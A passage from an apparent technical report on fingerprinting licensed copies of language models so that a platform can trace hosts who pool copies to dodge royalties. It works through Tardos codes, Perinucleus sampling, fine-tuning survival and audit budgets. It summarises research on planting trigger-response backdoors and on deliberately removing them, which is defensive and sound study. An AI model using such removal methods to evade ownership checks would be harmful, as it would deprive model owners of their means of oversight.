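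Cheng and colleagues extend reservation in a second scheme, designed for coalitions that choose freely. For every possible set of K copies, the platform plants several fingerprints that only those copies carry. Each planted response adds a point to every copy in its set. The real coalition has to give the responses reserved for its own set, because all its members hold them. It may give others too, but each of those adds a point to at least one member, while the points for outsiders are spread over many copies. With enough fingerprints per set, the highest score belongs to a guilty copy with probability at least 1 − δ.

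The number of fingerprints per set grows only with log(N/δ), but the number of sets grows roughly as N to the power K. There are 166,167,000 ways to choose three copies from 1,000. The formula in the proof gives about five fingerprints per set at an error rate of 1%, or about 830 million in total and 2.5 million in each copy. Cheng and colleagues call the number prohibitive even for moderate K, but believe a better scheme is possible.

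Random assignment needs far fewer fingerprints than reserving one for each possible coalition, because the same fingerprint can serve many coalitions. With p = 0.243 and 1,000 copies, about 243 copies carry any given fingerprint, and 2.36 million different groups of three can be formed from them. If any of these groups turns out to be the coalition, the fingerprint is evidence against it.

### What still grows in proportion to N

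Each copy still needs its own weights, and the usual way to make them is a separate fine-tuning run. Cheng and colleagues needed an hour for 1,024 fingerprints. At that rate, a thousand copies would take their machine six weeks, or 42 such machines a day. Training time may be less predictable with other methods. Russinovich and colleagues continue training until the model gives every planted response with a probability of at least 90%. On eight A100 graphics processors, their runs took from about eight minutes to more than ten hours, and three runs of one setup on the same model took 523, 611 and 71 minutes.

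Each copy is also a large file. At two bytes per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. A thousand copies need 16 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. For a model with a trillion parameters, each copy would take up two terabytes, and a thousand would need two petabytes. The platform could delete the files, since scoring needs only the table of fingerprints, but it would then have to rebuild a copy if a host lost its own.

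A platform could reduce both costs by storing a fingerprinted low-rank adapter, a small file of changes to a model's weights, for each host and merging it into the base model just before delivery. Russinovich and colleagues also planted fingerprints in such adapters, and needed at most two questions to prove ownership of one. Merging matters because a host that received the adapter as a separate file could leave it out.

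*Fingerprint Vector* (2024) reduces the training needed to fingerprint many models. Its method fine-tunes a base model once, takes the difference between the new and old weights, and adds this difference to other models descended from the same base. This puts the same fingerprint in every model, but a platform needs a different selection of fingerprints in each copy. The platform might train a separate difference for each fingerprint and add the selected ones to each copy. The number of training runs would then depend on M, which hardly grows with N, and making a new copy would only require adding differences. But several hundred differences in one model could well interfere with each other, so this would need testing.

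For image generators, Fei and colleagues have already removed the need for a separate training run for each copy. They train the generator together with a network that turns a user's code into settings for a few added layers. To issue a new copy, the owner feeds in a new code and inserts the resulting settings. However, Fei and colleagues doubt that existing methods can carry enough bits for the codes that trace coalitions, and 48 bits is far short of the thousand or so fingerprints calculated above.

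### The time it takes to score every copy

The platform normally calculates a score for every copy, so this work also grows in proportion to N. The same is true of methods for tracing leaked media. *On Anti-collusion Codes for Averaging Attack in Multimedia Fingerprinting* (2025) gives an algorithm that finds every member of a coalition in time proportional to the product of the number of users, the code length and the largest coalition size.

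In *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes*, Laarhoven (2019) shows how to avoid scoring most users. He treats each user's list of marks as a point in a space with one dimension per mark, and the coalition's answers as another point. A high score means that the two points lie in similar directions. The owner sorts the users into buckets in advance, so that users with similar lists usually share a bucket. After a leak, the owner finds the buckets that match the coalition's answers and scores only the users in them.

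Laarhoven tested this on 100,000 innocent users and coalitions of three, with codes of 5,000 marks. Finding the buckets and scoring their contents took about 5,800 calculations instead of 100,000, so the search was 17 times faster, but it used about twice the memory. On average, the search found about one of the three members. In some runs it found none, and the owner would then have to search more buckets or score everybody.

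The advantage shrinks for larger coalitions because their members' scores stand out less from everyone else's. Without extra memory, the theoretical search time grows as N^0.75 for two members, N^0.89 for three and N^0.97 for six. For ten members, it would be almost proportional to N.

A platform with a few thousand hosts has little need for this. Scoring 1,000 copies on 2,048 fingerprints takes about two million table look-ups, which a laptop can do almost instantly. Planted fingerprints are scarcer than computation, so it may make sense to use more computation to reduce the number of fingerprints needed. Laarhoven notes that joint decoders, which score groups of users together, perform better than methods that score users one at a time, but that people often dismiss them as too slow. With 1,000 copies, an ordinary computer could probably score all 166 million groups of three within minutes,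 but it could not score all of the roughly 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten.

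## How fast does the number of fingerprints grow with the size of the coalition?

Under the schemes described so far, a platform that issues a million copies instead of a thousand needs about 60% more fingerprints. Preparing for a larger coalition can require far more fingerprints, depending on what the coalition does when its copies disagree. The papers mostly give general formulas, so unless noted otherwise, the figures below come from applying those formulas to a platform with 1,000 copies and an accepted error rate of 1%.

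### Coalitions that refuse to answer

In the group-clearing procedure of Cheng and colleagues, the number of fingerprints grows in proportion to K² log N + K⁴ log K, where K is the coalition size and N is the number of copies. For K = 10 and N = 1,000, leaving out constants, the first term is about 690 and the second is about 23,000, so the total depends mostly on coalition size. Increasing N to a million would raise the first term to about 1,400 and leave the second unchanged, while increasing K to 20 would raise the second to about 480,000. Each copy also carries most of the fingerprints, because each fingerprint goes into every copy outside one of the K + 1 groups. For K = 10, a copy carries ten-elevenths of them.

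Most of this cost seems to come from the procedure, since random assignment can trace a refusing coalition much more cheaply. Suppose the platform puts each fingerprint into each copy with probability 10/11. All ten members carry a given fingerprint with probability (10/11)¹⁰, or about 39%, and the service then gives the planted response. That response clears every copy that lacks the fingerprint. A single fingerprint clears a particular innocent copy with probability

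(10/11)¹⁰ × 1/11 ≈ 3.5%.

For a coalition of 10, about 323 fingerprints are enough to clear all the innocent copies with 99% probability, and each copy carries about 294 of them. For a coalition of 20, with the chance that a copy carries any given fingerprint raised to 20/21, the total is about 636. The number of fingerprints needed is then roughly proportional to the coalition size, K.

This calculation covers only coalitions that refuse whenever their copies disagree. As with the group procedure, a coalition that chooses freely how to respond could lead the platform to clear guilty copies.

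### Coalitions that choose freely

Nasery and colleagues prove a guarantee for this harder case, using their random assignment and running score and assuming the unanimity condition. With N copies and a coalition of at most K, it identifies a member with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of fingerprints is of the order of

2ᴷ Kᴷ⁺¹ log(N/δ).

In the proof, each copy carries a given fingerprint with probability p = 1/(2K), half the 1/K at which a coalition could hide among innocent copies. All K members of the coalition carry that fingerprint with probability pᴷ, so they share F ≈ Mpᴷ of the M fingerprints. The coalition has to reveal these shared fingerprints.

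The coalition may also reveal E further responses. It does best if each of these belongs to only one member and the members take equal shares, so that every member scores F + E/K. Nasery and colleagues show that the coalition's best choice against their bound is E = F(K − 2). For example, if ten members share 100 fingerprints and reveal only those, each member matches every response the auditor receives. If they reveal 800 more, each member matches 180 out of 900, or 20%. An innocent copy matches 5% on average, so the members still stand out, but less than before.

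Even against this strategy, the platform needs only F = 2K ln(2N/δ) shared responses, which is 244 for a coalition of ten. The difficulty is getting them. To allow for bad luck, the proof asks for twice that number on average, so the platform must plant

M = 4K(2K)ᴷ ln(2N/δ)

fingerprints in total. Each copy carries a fraction 1/(2K) of them.

| Largest coalition, K | Fingerprints in total, M | Load per copy |
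| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,560 | 390 |
| 3 | 31,600 | 5,300 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |

Nasery and colleagues report planting at most 24,576 fingerprints in one copy, which is enough for their guarantee to cover three colluding copies but not four. They expect the poor scaling to matter little in practice, because a coalition of K copies pays K times as much to answer each query. However, Cheng and colleagues suggest planning for coalitions of about ten copies, for which the formula requires far more fingerprints than Nasery and colleagues report planting.

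The scheme would still fail against a coalition of that size even with a sharper proof. With p = 1/20, the probability that ten copies all share a given fingerprint is about one in ten trillion. Raising p to 1/10, the highest value this scoring rule allows, would increase that probability to only one in ten billion. If the copies share no fingerprint, the coalition can suppress every planted response, leaving the platform with no score to compare.

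### The three-copy experiment

For small coalitions, the proof requires far more fingerprints than the scheme appears to need. In the simulation by Nasery and colleagues, with p = 0.243, about 2,048 fingerprints, or 500 per copy, were enough to trace three-copy coalitions almost every time, even when the coalitions used the E = F(K − 2) strategy from the proof. For the 2,048 copies in that simulation and a 1% error rate, the proved condition requires about 33,500 fingerprints, or 5,600 per copy.

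Two differences explain this factor of 16. The simulation used a higher p than the 1/6 in the proof, so each fingerprint was about three times as likely to reach all three members. The simulation also succeeded with about 29 shared fingerprints, whereas the proof requires 155 because it uses conservative bounds on the chance that an innocent copy gets a high score.

Nasery and colleagues did not simulate larger coalitions. If we guess, optimistically, that 29 shared fingerprints are always enough and that p falls in proportion to 1/K, a coalition of four would require about 27,000 fingerprints, or 4,900 per copy. A coalition of five would require about 450,000, or 65,000 per copy, again more than Nasery and colleagues ever planted. The simple scheme probably stops being practical at four or five copies.

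### Fingerprinting codes

Film and music companies faced the same problem much earlier. They hid marks in each customer's copy, and customers compared copies to find and remove the marks. A fingerprinting code is a rule for distributing marks so that a copy made by pooling several others can still be traced to one of the people who made it. In 1998, Dan Boneh and James Shaw published a code in which the total number of marks, called the code's length, grows as K⁴ log N. *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, by Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, gives the formula in more detail as K⁴ ln(N/δ) ln(1/δ). For K = 10, that is about 530,000 marks before multiplying by any constant factor.

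In 2003, Gábor Tardos reduced the growth to K² log N. He also proved that no code can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A platform that doubles K therefore needs about four times as many marks, whereas the condition of Nasery and colleagues would multiply the number by millions or more once K reached five.

Like their scheme, Tardos's code gives each copy its marks at random. The main difference is that the probability p varies from mark to mark. The platform draws a secret probability for each mark, called its bias, and then gives the mark to each copy with that probability. Tardos drew the biases from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. The platform picks an angle r at random between 0 and 90 degrees and sets p = sin² r, leaving out the most extreme values.

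Laarhoven and de Weger (2018), in *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited*, also describe a version by Nuida and colleagues that uses only a few biases. For a coalition of ten, its formulas give five biases of about 5%, 23%, 50%, 77% and 95%, each used for roughly a fifth of the marks, so some marks are in nearly every copy and others in very few. All ten members would carry about 14% of the marks, or about 690 out of 5,000, and all would lack another 14%. With a single bias of 1/20, almost certainly no mark would be in all ten copies.

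### How the scores work

Tardos's original scoring rule ignored ordinary answers. Laarhoven describes a later, symmetric rule by Škorić, Katzenbeisser and Celik, which counts them as well. Suppose a mark's bias is p. When the auditor receives the planted response, a copy that carries the mark gains

√((1 − p)/p)

points, and a copy that lacks it loses

√(p/(1 − p)).

When the auditor receives an ordinary answer, the signs reverse. For a mark that 90% of copies carry, a planted response adds a third of a point to each carrier's score and subtracts three points from every other copy's. The deduction is larger because lacking such a common mark is strong evidence of innocence, while carrying it is only weak evidence of guilt. The platform adds up the points over all marks and accuses any copy whose total exceeds a fixed threshold.

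With these weights, an innocent copy's score averages zero whatever the coalition does, with a standard deviation of √M after M marks.

The coalition cannot hold its members' scores down in the same way. It has no choice about marks that all its copies carry or that none of them carries, and both kinds raise the members' scores. Where the copies differ, it can choose whether to include the mark, but the biases follow a distribution under which neither choice changes the members' combined score on average. For large coalitions, the combined score rises by about 2/π, or 0.64, per mark. The average member therefore reaches about 0.64M/K, and at least one member scores at least that much.

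This is where the square of K comes from. If innocent scores follow a bell curve, the chance that one of them reaches 0.64M/K is at most about

exp(−(2/π)² M/(2K²)).

Multiplying by N and requiring the result to be no more than δ gives

M ≥ (π²/2) K² ln(N/δ) ≈ 4.93 K² ln(N/δ).

Doubling the size of the coalition halves its members' average score. The spread of innocent scores grows only as √M, where M is the number of marks, so the platform needs four times as many marks to separate guilty from innocent as clearly as before.

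The biases have to stay secret, which Laarhoven calls crucial for the code. Suppose a coalition knew that 90% of copies carry a certain mark and that only five of its own ten copies do. It could lower its members' combined score by about 13 points by giving the planted response. Without the list of biases, it can only guess a mark's bias from how many of its own copies carry the mark, and on average the guess doesn't help.

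### How many marks a coalition of ten requires

Tardos proved his result with a constant of 100 in front of K² ln(N/δ), and later researchers reduced it considerably. As K grows, the limit of the constant for this symmetric scoring rule is 4.93, and the lowest possible for any scheme is 2. Laarhoven reports that better decoding methods have since reached 2.

Neither limit guarantees anything for a coalition of ten. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2018) proves that a constant of 23.79 is enough for every coalition of two or more, and gives formulas for finding a smaller constant when K and the error rates are known. For K = 10 and 1,000 copies, with a 1% chance of accusing anyone innocent and a 1% chance of missing the whole coalition, the smallest constant the formulas allow is about 10.6.

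| Constant | Basis | Marks for K = 10 | Load per copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | Tardos's original proof | 115,000 | 57,500 |
| 23.79 | Proved for every K from 2 upwards | 27,400 | 13,700 |
| 10.6 | Same proof, adjusted to K = 10 | 12,200 | 6,100 |
| 4.93 | Large-K limit for symmetric scoring | 5,700 | 2,800 |
| 2 | Large-K limit for any scheme | 2,300 | 1,150 |

The load is half the total because the biases are symmetric around 50%, so an average copy carries half the marks.

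The best provable figure for ten copies is therefore about 12,200 marks, but the true requirement may be well below that because, as Laarhoven and de Weger note, the known proof methods are not tight. If scores follow a bell curve, their estimate for the version with five biases gives a constant of about 4.0, or 4,600 marks, before adding any margin against missing the coalition. A platform could also accept more misses. Škorić and colleagues say film companies often do, because they can gather evidence from several films. With a 50% chance of missing the coalition, the provable total would fall from 12,200 to about 9,800.

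Even 4,600 marks would be too many for a film. Škorić and colleagues put the practical capacity of video at about seven marks a minute, so a two-hour film can hold about 840. A language model can hold more, so a code that was impractical for films may suit it better.

### Using the codes in a language model

In a language model, each mark would be a fingerprint, and the code would change only how the platform chooses which copies carry each fingerprint and how it counts the answers. The platform could still issue copies one at a time, because the choice of fingerprints for a new copy depends only on the secret biases. But it would have to reserve the whole set of keys for one investigation, since a key is no longer secret once the auditor has sent it.

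Refusals do not weaken the guarantee. Škorić and colleagues point out that when a mark has only two possible values, the owner can read an illegible mark as either one. An auditor can therefore record a refusal as an ordinary answer. Under the unanimity condition, the coalition can refuse only when its copies disagree, and in those cases it could already give an ordinary answer.

A platform might try to shorten the code by planting several alternative responses to the same key, as Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues did with the labels on their trigger pictures. Laarhoven and de Weger cite results showing that the shortest possible code shrinks in proportion to the number of alternatives, given unlimited computing power, but no practical scheme had achieved this when they wrote. More alternatives also make refusals more damaging. In the extreme case, every copy has its own response to one key,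 and a coalition that gives any of those responses exposes a member. But its copies always disagree on that key, so it can refuse to answer and reveal nothing.

Fingerprints that disappear during fine-tuning are a bigger problem, because they make the platform less likely to catch the coalition. If a fraction s of the marks shared by all members still work for the coalition as a whole, the members' combined score rises only s times as fast, and the code has to be 1/s² times as long. Innocent hosts remain protected. The proof that their scores average zero requires only that the service's answers be independent of which marks an innocent copy carries, and fine-tuning someone else's copy doesn't change that.

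At the 77% survival rate that Nasery and colleagues measured, the platform would need about 1.7 times as many marks if all ten members' copies lost the same ones. If the copies lost fingerprints independently, only 0.77¹⁰, or 7%, of the shared marks would survive in every copy, and the code would have to be nearly 190 times as long. Planting 16 fingerprints for each mark, and counting the mark as present if any responds, would reduce the requirement to about 32 times as many fingerprints. With the large-K limit of 5,700 marks, that is still around 180,000 fingerprints. Whether separately fine-tuned copies tend to lose the same fingerprints may therefore matter more to a platform than the constant in a proof.

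Nobody appears to have published a test of a Tardos code built from secret key-response pairs in a language model. The closest recent work has a different purpose or setting. The scheme by Liu and colleagues relies on token probabilities instead of planted responses, and Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues worked with image classifiers. *ZK-Trace* (2026) cites their work alongside papers on Tardos codes, but it deals with tracing collusion in a shared system for monitoring interference with satellite navigation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) find in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* that the amount of text needed to identify which of N users generated it grows with log N, but their main result concerns text from one user, not a service that combines several marked copies.

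A useful first experiment would be to plant a code for three or four copies in a small model, fine-tune each copy separately, and then let the coalition compare the copies' answers. It would also show how many of the shared fingerprints survive in all the copies.

### When the coalition is larger than planned

A platform has to guess K, and if it guesses too low, the scheme of Nasery and colleagues fails abruptly. With their simulation settings, three copies share about 29 fingerprints, four share seven and five share fewer than two. Ten copies would almost certainly share none.

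If the coalition refuses whenever its copies disagree, seven shared responses are usually enough to identify its members. With only two shared responses, about 120 innocent copies would carry both fingerprints and tie with the five guilty ones. The rule as written always selects the copy with the highest score, so a platform using it would probably accuse an innocent host. The platform would need to add a minimum score below which it accuses nobody.

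Clearing copies by groups tolerates more guilty copies when the coalition refuses. With K = 10 there are 11 groups, and a round clears a group only if it contains no guilty copy. Twelve guilty copies could occupy all 11 groups, but a random grouping would leave three or four groups without one on average. Twenty guilty copies would leave one or two. The auditor can therefore still clear innocent copies, though more slowly, and never clears a guilty copy as long as the coalition keeps refusing.

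Škorić and colleagues define two separate guarantees for a Tardos code. The threshold limits false accusations against innocent hosts for coalitions of any size, but the guarantee of catching at least one colluder applies only to coalitions of up to K hosts. A larger coalition therefore makes it more likely that the platform accuses nobody.

The likelihood of escape rises gradually at first as a coalition outgrows the size the code was built for. For a code of 5,700 marks built for ten copies, the large-K formulas give a threshold of about 360 points and a standard deviation of about 75 for an innocent score. Members of a coalition of ten average about 360 points. With 12 members, the average is about 300, and at least one member would probably still exceed the threshold by chance, unless the coalition found a way to even out its members' scores. With 20 members, the average falls to about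 180, and most coalitions would probably escape.

The choice of biases affects this margin. Laarhoven and de Weger note that continuous biases, like Tardos's original ones, still give a good chance of catching a coalition slightly larger than expected. A code with a few fixed biases needs fewer marks but is tuned to a particular coalition size. A platform unsure how many copies its hosts might pool may do better with the longer code, which uses continuous biases. It has to choose before it issues the first copy because, although it can add hosts later, it cannot add marks to copies already issued.

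## How many fingerprints can one copy carry, and how many audits do they allow?

Tracing a coalition of three takes about 500 fingerprints in each copy, and tracing a coalition of ten takes several thousand, even with a good code. Adding a fingerprint means training the model to continue a prompt in a way it otherwise wouldn't, and enough of this training makes the model worse at ordinary work. The platform has to fit in all these fingerprints and still have a model that hosts want to pay for. Audits also use up fingerprints, because an auditor can rely on each key only once.

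### Why random responses to natural keys damage a model

Cheng and colleagues planted fingerprints in Mistral 7B using two kinds of key and measured the model's accuracy on six sets of multiple-choice questions. With keys made of random tokens, accuracy held up until the number of fingerprints became very large. Keys in ordinary English lowered accuracy significantly, and the loss seemed to be about the same regardless of the number of fingerprints. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting, because training on new examples overwrites what the network learned before.

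Training the model on a string of random tokens probably changes its other outputs little, because the string resembles nothing else the model processes. But an English key shares its words with many ordinary sentences. If the platform trains the model to follow "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role" with "carburettor", the same change in the weights will slightly alter the model's predictions after other sentences about proteins.

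The change also has to be large. If the model originally gives "carburettor" one chance in a million, raising that to 90% means multiplying the odds by about nine million. For a word that starts at 4%, or odds of 1 to 24, the odds only need to be multiplied by 216. The training loss, −log p(y | x), starts at 13.8 for the first word and 3.2 for the second.

Since hosts could easily spot random keys, the platform has to keep the natural ones and look for responses that disturb the model less.

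### Perinucleus sampling

Nasery and colleagues choose responses that the original model considers possible but would seldom give. They call the method Perinucleus sampling, because it picks from just outside the "nucleus", the usual name for the small set of most probable next tokens. It works like this:

1. Send the key to the original model and rank all possible next tokens by probability.
2. Add up the probabilities from the top until they reach a threshold t. The tokens counted so far are the nucleus.
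3. Take the next k tokens on the list and choose one of them at random.
4. For a longer response, let the model continue from that token in its own words.

Nasery and colleagues set t to 0.8 and k to 3. The following example uses the key and response quoted earlier from their paper, but its probabilities are invented.

| Token after "... they play a vital role" | Probability | Running total | Use |
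| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| in | 76% | 76% | In the nucleus |
| within | 6% | 82% | In the nucleus |
| for | 5% | 87% | Candidate |
| as | 4% | 91% | Candidate |
| throughout | 2% | 93% | Candidate |
| All others | 7% | 100% | Ignored |

If the randomly chosen word is "as", the model might continue with "enzymes in the body". The platform then trains the copy until it reliably gives this response to this key. The sentence is still good English and true, so the training needs to undo little of what the model has learned.

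Raising t would push the candidates further down the list, so other models would give the response by accident less often, but planting it would do more harm. With t at 0.8, everything outside the nucleus has a combined probability of at most 20%, so no candidate can start above that. An unmarked copy of the same model would have at most about a one in ten million chance of giving ten planted responses in a row.

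Nasery and colleagues also protect the model during training. Like Cheng and colleagues, they average the new weights with the original ones, which cancels much of the drift that the fingerprints don't need. They also mix ordinary text in with the fingerprints, so any change that makes the model worse at predicting normal text raises the training loss. Their settings were 0.75 for the averaging and 0.25 for the mixing.

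### From 1,024 fingerprints to 24,576

In 2024, the practical limit seemed to be about a thousand fingerprints per copy. Cheng and colleagues used random responses, natural keys and weight averaging to keep Mistral 7B close to its original accuracy with up to 1,024 fingerprints.

Even that number could lower a model's performance if the fingerprints also had to work inside a host's own instructions, or wrappers. Training with wrappers achieved this in the instruction-following version of Mistral 7B without lowering its benchmark score, but not in the base version. Without that training, 61.9% of the base version's fingerprint responses appeared under the test wrappers, and its benchmark score was 0.55. Training with wrappers raised the responses to 98.7% but cut the score to 0.46. With stronger averaging, the figures were 94.2% and 0.50. The number of fingerprints a model can hold therefore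 depends on what the platform needs them to withstand.

With Perinucleus sampling, Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, with little loss on benchmarks. They describe this as two orders of magnitude more than existing schemes, although it is only 24 times the number Cheng and colleagues had reached. They presented the work at NeurIPS 2025, and nobody appears to have published a higher count since. Researchers in 2026 seem to have worked more on making ownership tests hard to defeat than on adding more fingerprints.

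Planting this many fingerprints would take a day per copy at Cheng and colleagues' training speed, or nearly three years for a thousand copies on one machine.

A successful planting doesn't settle how many fingerprints are useful. Cheng and colleagues define a model's fingerprint capacity as the number of pairs an auditor can use successfully, one after another, when the platform plants them in the best possible way and the host then does its best to erase them without spoiling the model. In symbols, with P for the planting method and R for the removal method,

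capacity = max over P of min over R of (number of keys that still work).

They call finding this number an important open problem. Nasery and colleagues' figure of 24,576 fingerprints is based on only the planting half of the definition, so the same model's capacity could be much lower.

### How many survive ordinary fine-tuning

Most hosts will fine-tune their copies for honest reasons. Cheng and colleagues simulated this by training fingerprinted models for three passes over Alpaca, a standard set of about 50,000 instructions with answers.

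| Fingerprints planted | Still working afterwards | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 63 | 98% |
| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26% |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

The last doubling added 4,096 fingerprints, but the number that worked rose by only 122. So with random responses, a platform that expects its hosts to fine-tune gains almost nothing by planting more than two thousand.

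Perinucleus responses last much better. When Nasery and colleagues planted 8,192 fingerprints, more than 60% survived ordinary fine-tuning, which is at least 4,900 and over four times as many as in the table. The two teams used different base models, so the responses may not explain all of the difference. But it makes sense that they would help, since training on ordinary text does less to suppress a plausible phrase than an absurd one. Survival improved further when Nasery and colleagues simulated later fine-tuning while planting the fingerprints, a form of meta-learning.

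The share of fingerprints that survive still falls as their number grows. It was 77% for 1,024 Perinucleus fingerprints and a little over 60% for 8,192, an average drop of five or six percentage points per doubling. If that trend continued, about half of 24,576 would survive, but this estimate extrapolates from two points and could easily be wrong.

### Why a tested key is spent

Cheng and colleagues assume that an auditor can use each key only once. When the platform accuses a host, it has to show what the auditor asked, what the service answered and that no permission existed. The host then knows the prompt and response, and can train the response away or refuse that prompt in future. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in a lawsuit, where an owner has to show at least one prompt-response pair to the accused company, which may pass it on to others.

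It is less clear whether a key can be reused after a test that leads to no accusation. The host receives thousands of queries and isn't told which ones were keys, so an auditor might be able to send the same key again next year. But the host can keep its logs, and a coalition whose copies disagreed about a prompt has reason to suspect it was a key, even if the platform never acts on the answer. Never reusing a key is a cautious rule, and probably the right one for evidence that may cost somebody a deposit.

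Sharing fingerprints between copies makes the problem worse. This is an inference from how the scheme works, and no published experiment appears to have tested it. In the simulation with 2,048 copies, each fingerprint was in about 498 of them. If the platform reveals a fingerprint to one host, and that host publishes or trades it, everyone whose copy carries it can remove it. A host that has just lost its deposit has little reason to keep the secret. The platform should therefore treat a revealed fingerprint as used up for every copy that carries it, which means that investigating one service leaves fewer fingerprints for investigating others.

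Unique fingerprints don't have this drawback, because revealing one harms only the copy that holds it. They are useless against coalitions but good enough for checking whether a lone host reports its queries. A platform might sensibly use unique fingerprints for routine payment audits and shared ones for tracing.

### An audit budget

Suppose every copy carries 24,576 fingerprints, all of them shared, and the platform divides them into separate sets, one for each full test. For a coalition of three, each test uses about 500 fingerprints per copy, so the platform can run 49 tests. For a coalition of ten, a Tardos code uses about 2,840 per copy under the large-K estimate for 1,000 copies, which allows eight tests. If the platform instead uses the figure that Laarhoven and de Weger can prove, about 6,100 per copy, it can run four.

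Over a two-year licence, 49 tests would be about one a fortnight and eight would be one every three months. Testing one host with a shared key uses up that key for all hosts, so these limits apply to the whole platform, however many hosts it has.

Fine-tuning reduces the numbers by an amount that depends on whether all members of a coalition lose the same fingerprints. The table assumes that 60% of fingerprints survive in each copy, which is probably optimistic when a copy carries so many.

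| Largest coalition | Load per test | Tests if none are lost | Tests if all members lose the same 40% | Tests if members lose 40% independently |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 500 | 49 | 29 | 10 |
| 10 | 2,840 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

As in the earlier calculations, the load for three copies is divided by 0.6 if all members lose the same fingerprints and by 0.6³ if they lose them independently. For ten copies that lose the same fingerprints, the load is divided by 0.6², which gives about 7,900. If ten copies lose them independently, one test would need far more fingerprints than the model can hold. If only half the fingerprints survived in each copy, and all members lost the same ones, 24 tests would remain for a coalition of three and two for a coalition of ten.

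The risk of error also grows with each test. If each test has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is about 8% over eight tests and 39% over 49. Keeping the risk for the whole series to 1% requires longer codes, which leave room for fewer tests. The reduction is moderate because code length depends on the logarithm of the error rate. Before any losses to fine-tuning, about seven of the eight tests would remain for a coalition of ten, and 37 of the 49 for a coalition of three.

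Routine audits use fewer fingerprints than full coalition tests. By the formula for a lone host, the platform needs 132 fingerprints to catch a host that reports only 90% of its queries. If the platform set aside 2,640 unique fingerprints in each copy, it could audit every host 20 times and still have room for 43 full tests against coalitions of three.

The auditor can also begin with a short test. If a service runs a single unaltered copy from the simulation, its answers to 27 randomly chosen keys distinguish it from the other 2,047 copies with 99% probability. One set of 2,048 keys would provide about 75 of these tests. But the platform should not punish anybody based on a short test alone. Three colluding hosts who suppressed every response their copies disagreed on would probably return 27 ordinary answers, and on average about one innocent copy in the simulation would carry none of the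 27 fingerprints and so match those answers perfectly. A short test can settle simple cases, provided the platform ignores ordinary answers and moves to a full test when it receives too few planted ones.

A platform could replenish its stock of fingerprints by issuing new copies whenever licences come up for renewal. But the host keeps the old file, so it can compare two differently marked copies of the same model without anyone else's help. After several renewals, one company would hold as many copies as a coalition of several companies. Renewal works better when the new copy is also a better model, because the host then has less use for the old one.

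### Deliberate removal and the designers' replies

All these survival figures come from fine-tuning that was not meant to remove fingerprints. In September 2025, Nasery, Contente and colleagues reported in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that they had defeated ten published schemes, including Perinucleus, while keeping the models useful. If a host is determined to evade identification, the budget above is therefore an upper limit, and the number of useful tests could be zero.

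One response, from Xiong and colleagues, is to replace the fixed list of pairs with a rule. A registration authority picks a secret number, which determines the weights of a small separate network called an encoder. The encoder turns a sentence into a scrambled string, and the owner trains the model to recover the sentence from the string. To test a service, a judge encodes a sentence, sends the string and measures how closely the answer resembles the original. The match needn't be exact, and an error-correcting code repairs further damage, so a host can't escape detection by making small edits to its answers.

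Xiong and colleagues tested iSeal on 12 models with up to 13 billion parameters. It identified the marked model every time despite more than ten attacks, including attempts to make the model forget a pair that had become public. The two older schemes they compared it with often failed these tests. iSeal also kept its perfect score after ordinary fine-tuning in the four models for which they give figures.

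They describe the loss in performance as minimal, but it varied considerably between models. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, LLaMA2-13B dropped only from 60% to 59%, while Mistral 7B dropped from 64% to 55%, a large loss for a model that hosts are paying for.

If iSeal works, it would ease the problem of spent keys, because the judge can encode a new sentence for each test. But its security proof treats the encoder as a linear network and assumes the accused company has seen a limited number of pairs. It doesn't establish that the rule would stay secret through years of regular audits. The strings are also not natural language, so a host could recognise them as tests.

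iSeal as it stands doesn't solve the coalition problem either, because it only tests whether a service runs the owner's model. A platform could give each copy its own secret number, but that would be a unique fingerprint, which hosts can hide by comparing copies. To trace a coalition, the platform would have to train many such rules into each copy and share them between copies according to a code. Nobody appears to have tested how many of these rules one model can learn. There are about 10³⁸ possible secrets, which makes it unlikely that two owners choose the same one but doesn't affect how many fit into a model.

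*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes PROSE, which gives the model a distinctive way of answering across a whole subject area. PROSE detected the fingerprint in all 57 tests, covering three models under 19 conditions that included fine-tuning and active attacks. The fingerprint also passed to "student" models trained on a marked model's answers. When 5% of the student's training questions came from the marked subject, 57 out of 100 test answers showed the fingerprint, and with more such questions the number settled around 90. PROSE raised no false alarms on the three unmarked base models, but that sample is so small that a method that was wrong one time in five would pass the same check about half the time. Like iSeal, PROSE identifies the model's owner but not whose copy is running.

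Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, test for copying without planting a fingerprint. They ask the suspected service ordinary public questions and calculate how probable each token of its answers is under the owner's model and under several unrelated ones. A small network is trained to compare these probability patterns and classify whether the service is closer to the owner's model than to the others. They tested the method on models that had been fine-tuned, merged, compressed or given different instructions. With the false-alarm rate held at 3%, the method identified between 87% and 100% of the derived models for five of the six source models.

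The method can't tell licensed copies apart, since they are nearly the same model and would produce nearly the same patterns. But a platform could use it as a first check that uses up no keys, so that auditors send planted keys only to services that probably run the model. The check works better for some models than others. For Llama 3.1 8B, Yang and colleagues recognised only 54% of derived models, so an auditor who relied on the check would have missed nearly half of them.

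## When does it pay to pool copies?

Each test against a coalition of ten uses several thousand fingerprints per copy, so a platform needs to know whether hosts would form a coalition that large. Both Cheng et al. and Nasery et al. expect the cost of running every copy on every query to keep coalitions small. The size of a coalition depends on how the cost of the extra computing compares with the fees the hosts avoid.

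### The running-cost condition

Let c be the cost of the computing one copy needs to answer one query, and let f be the royalty the host owes for that query. An honest host pays c + f. A coalition of k copies pays kc and skips the royalty, so pooling is cheaper only if
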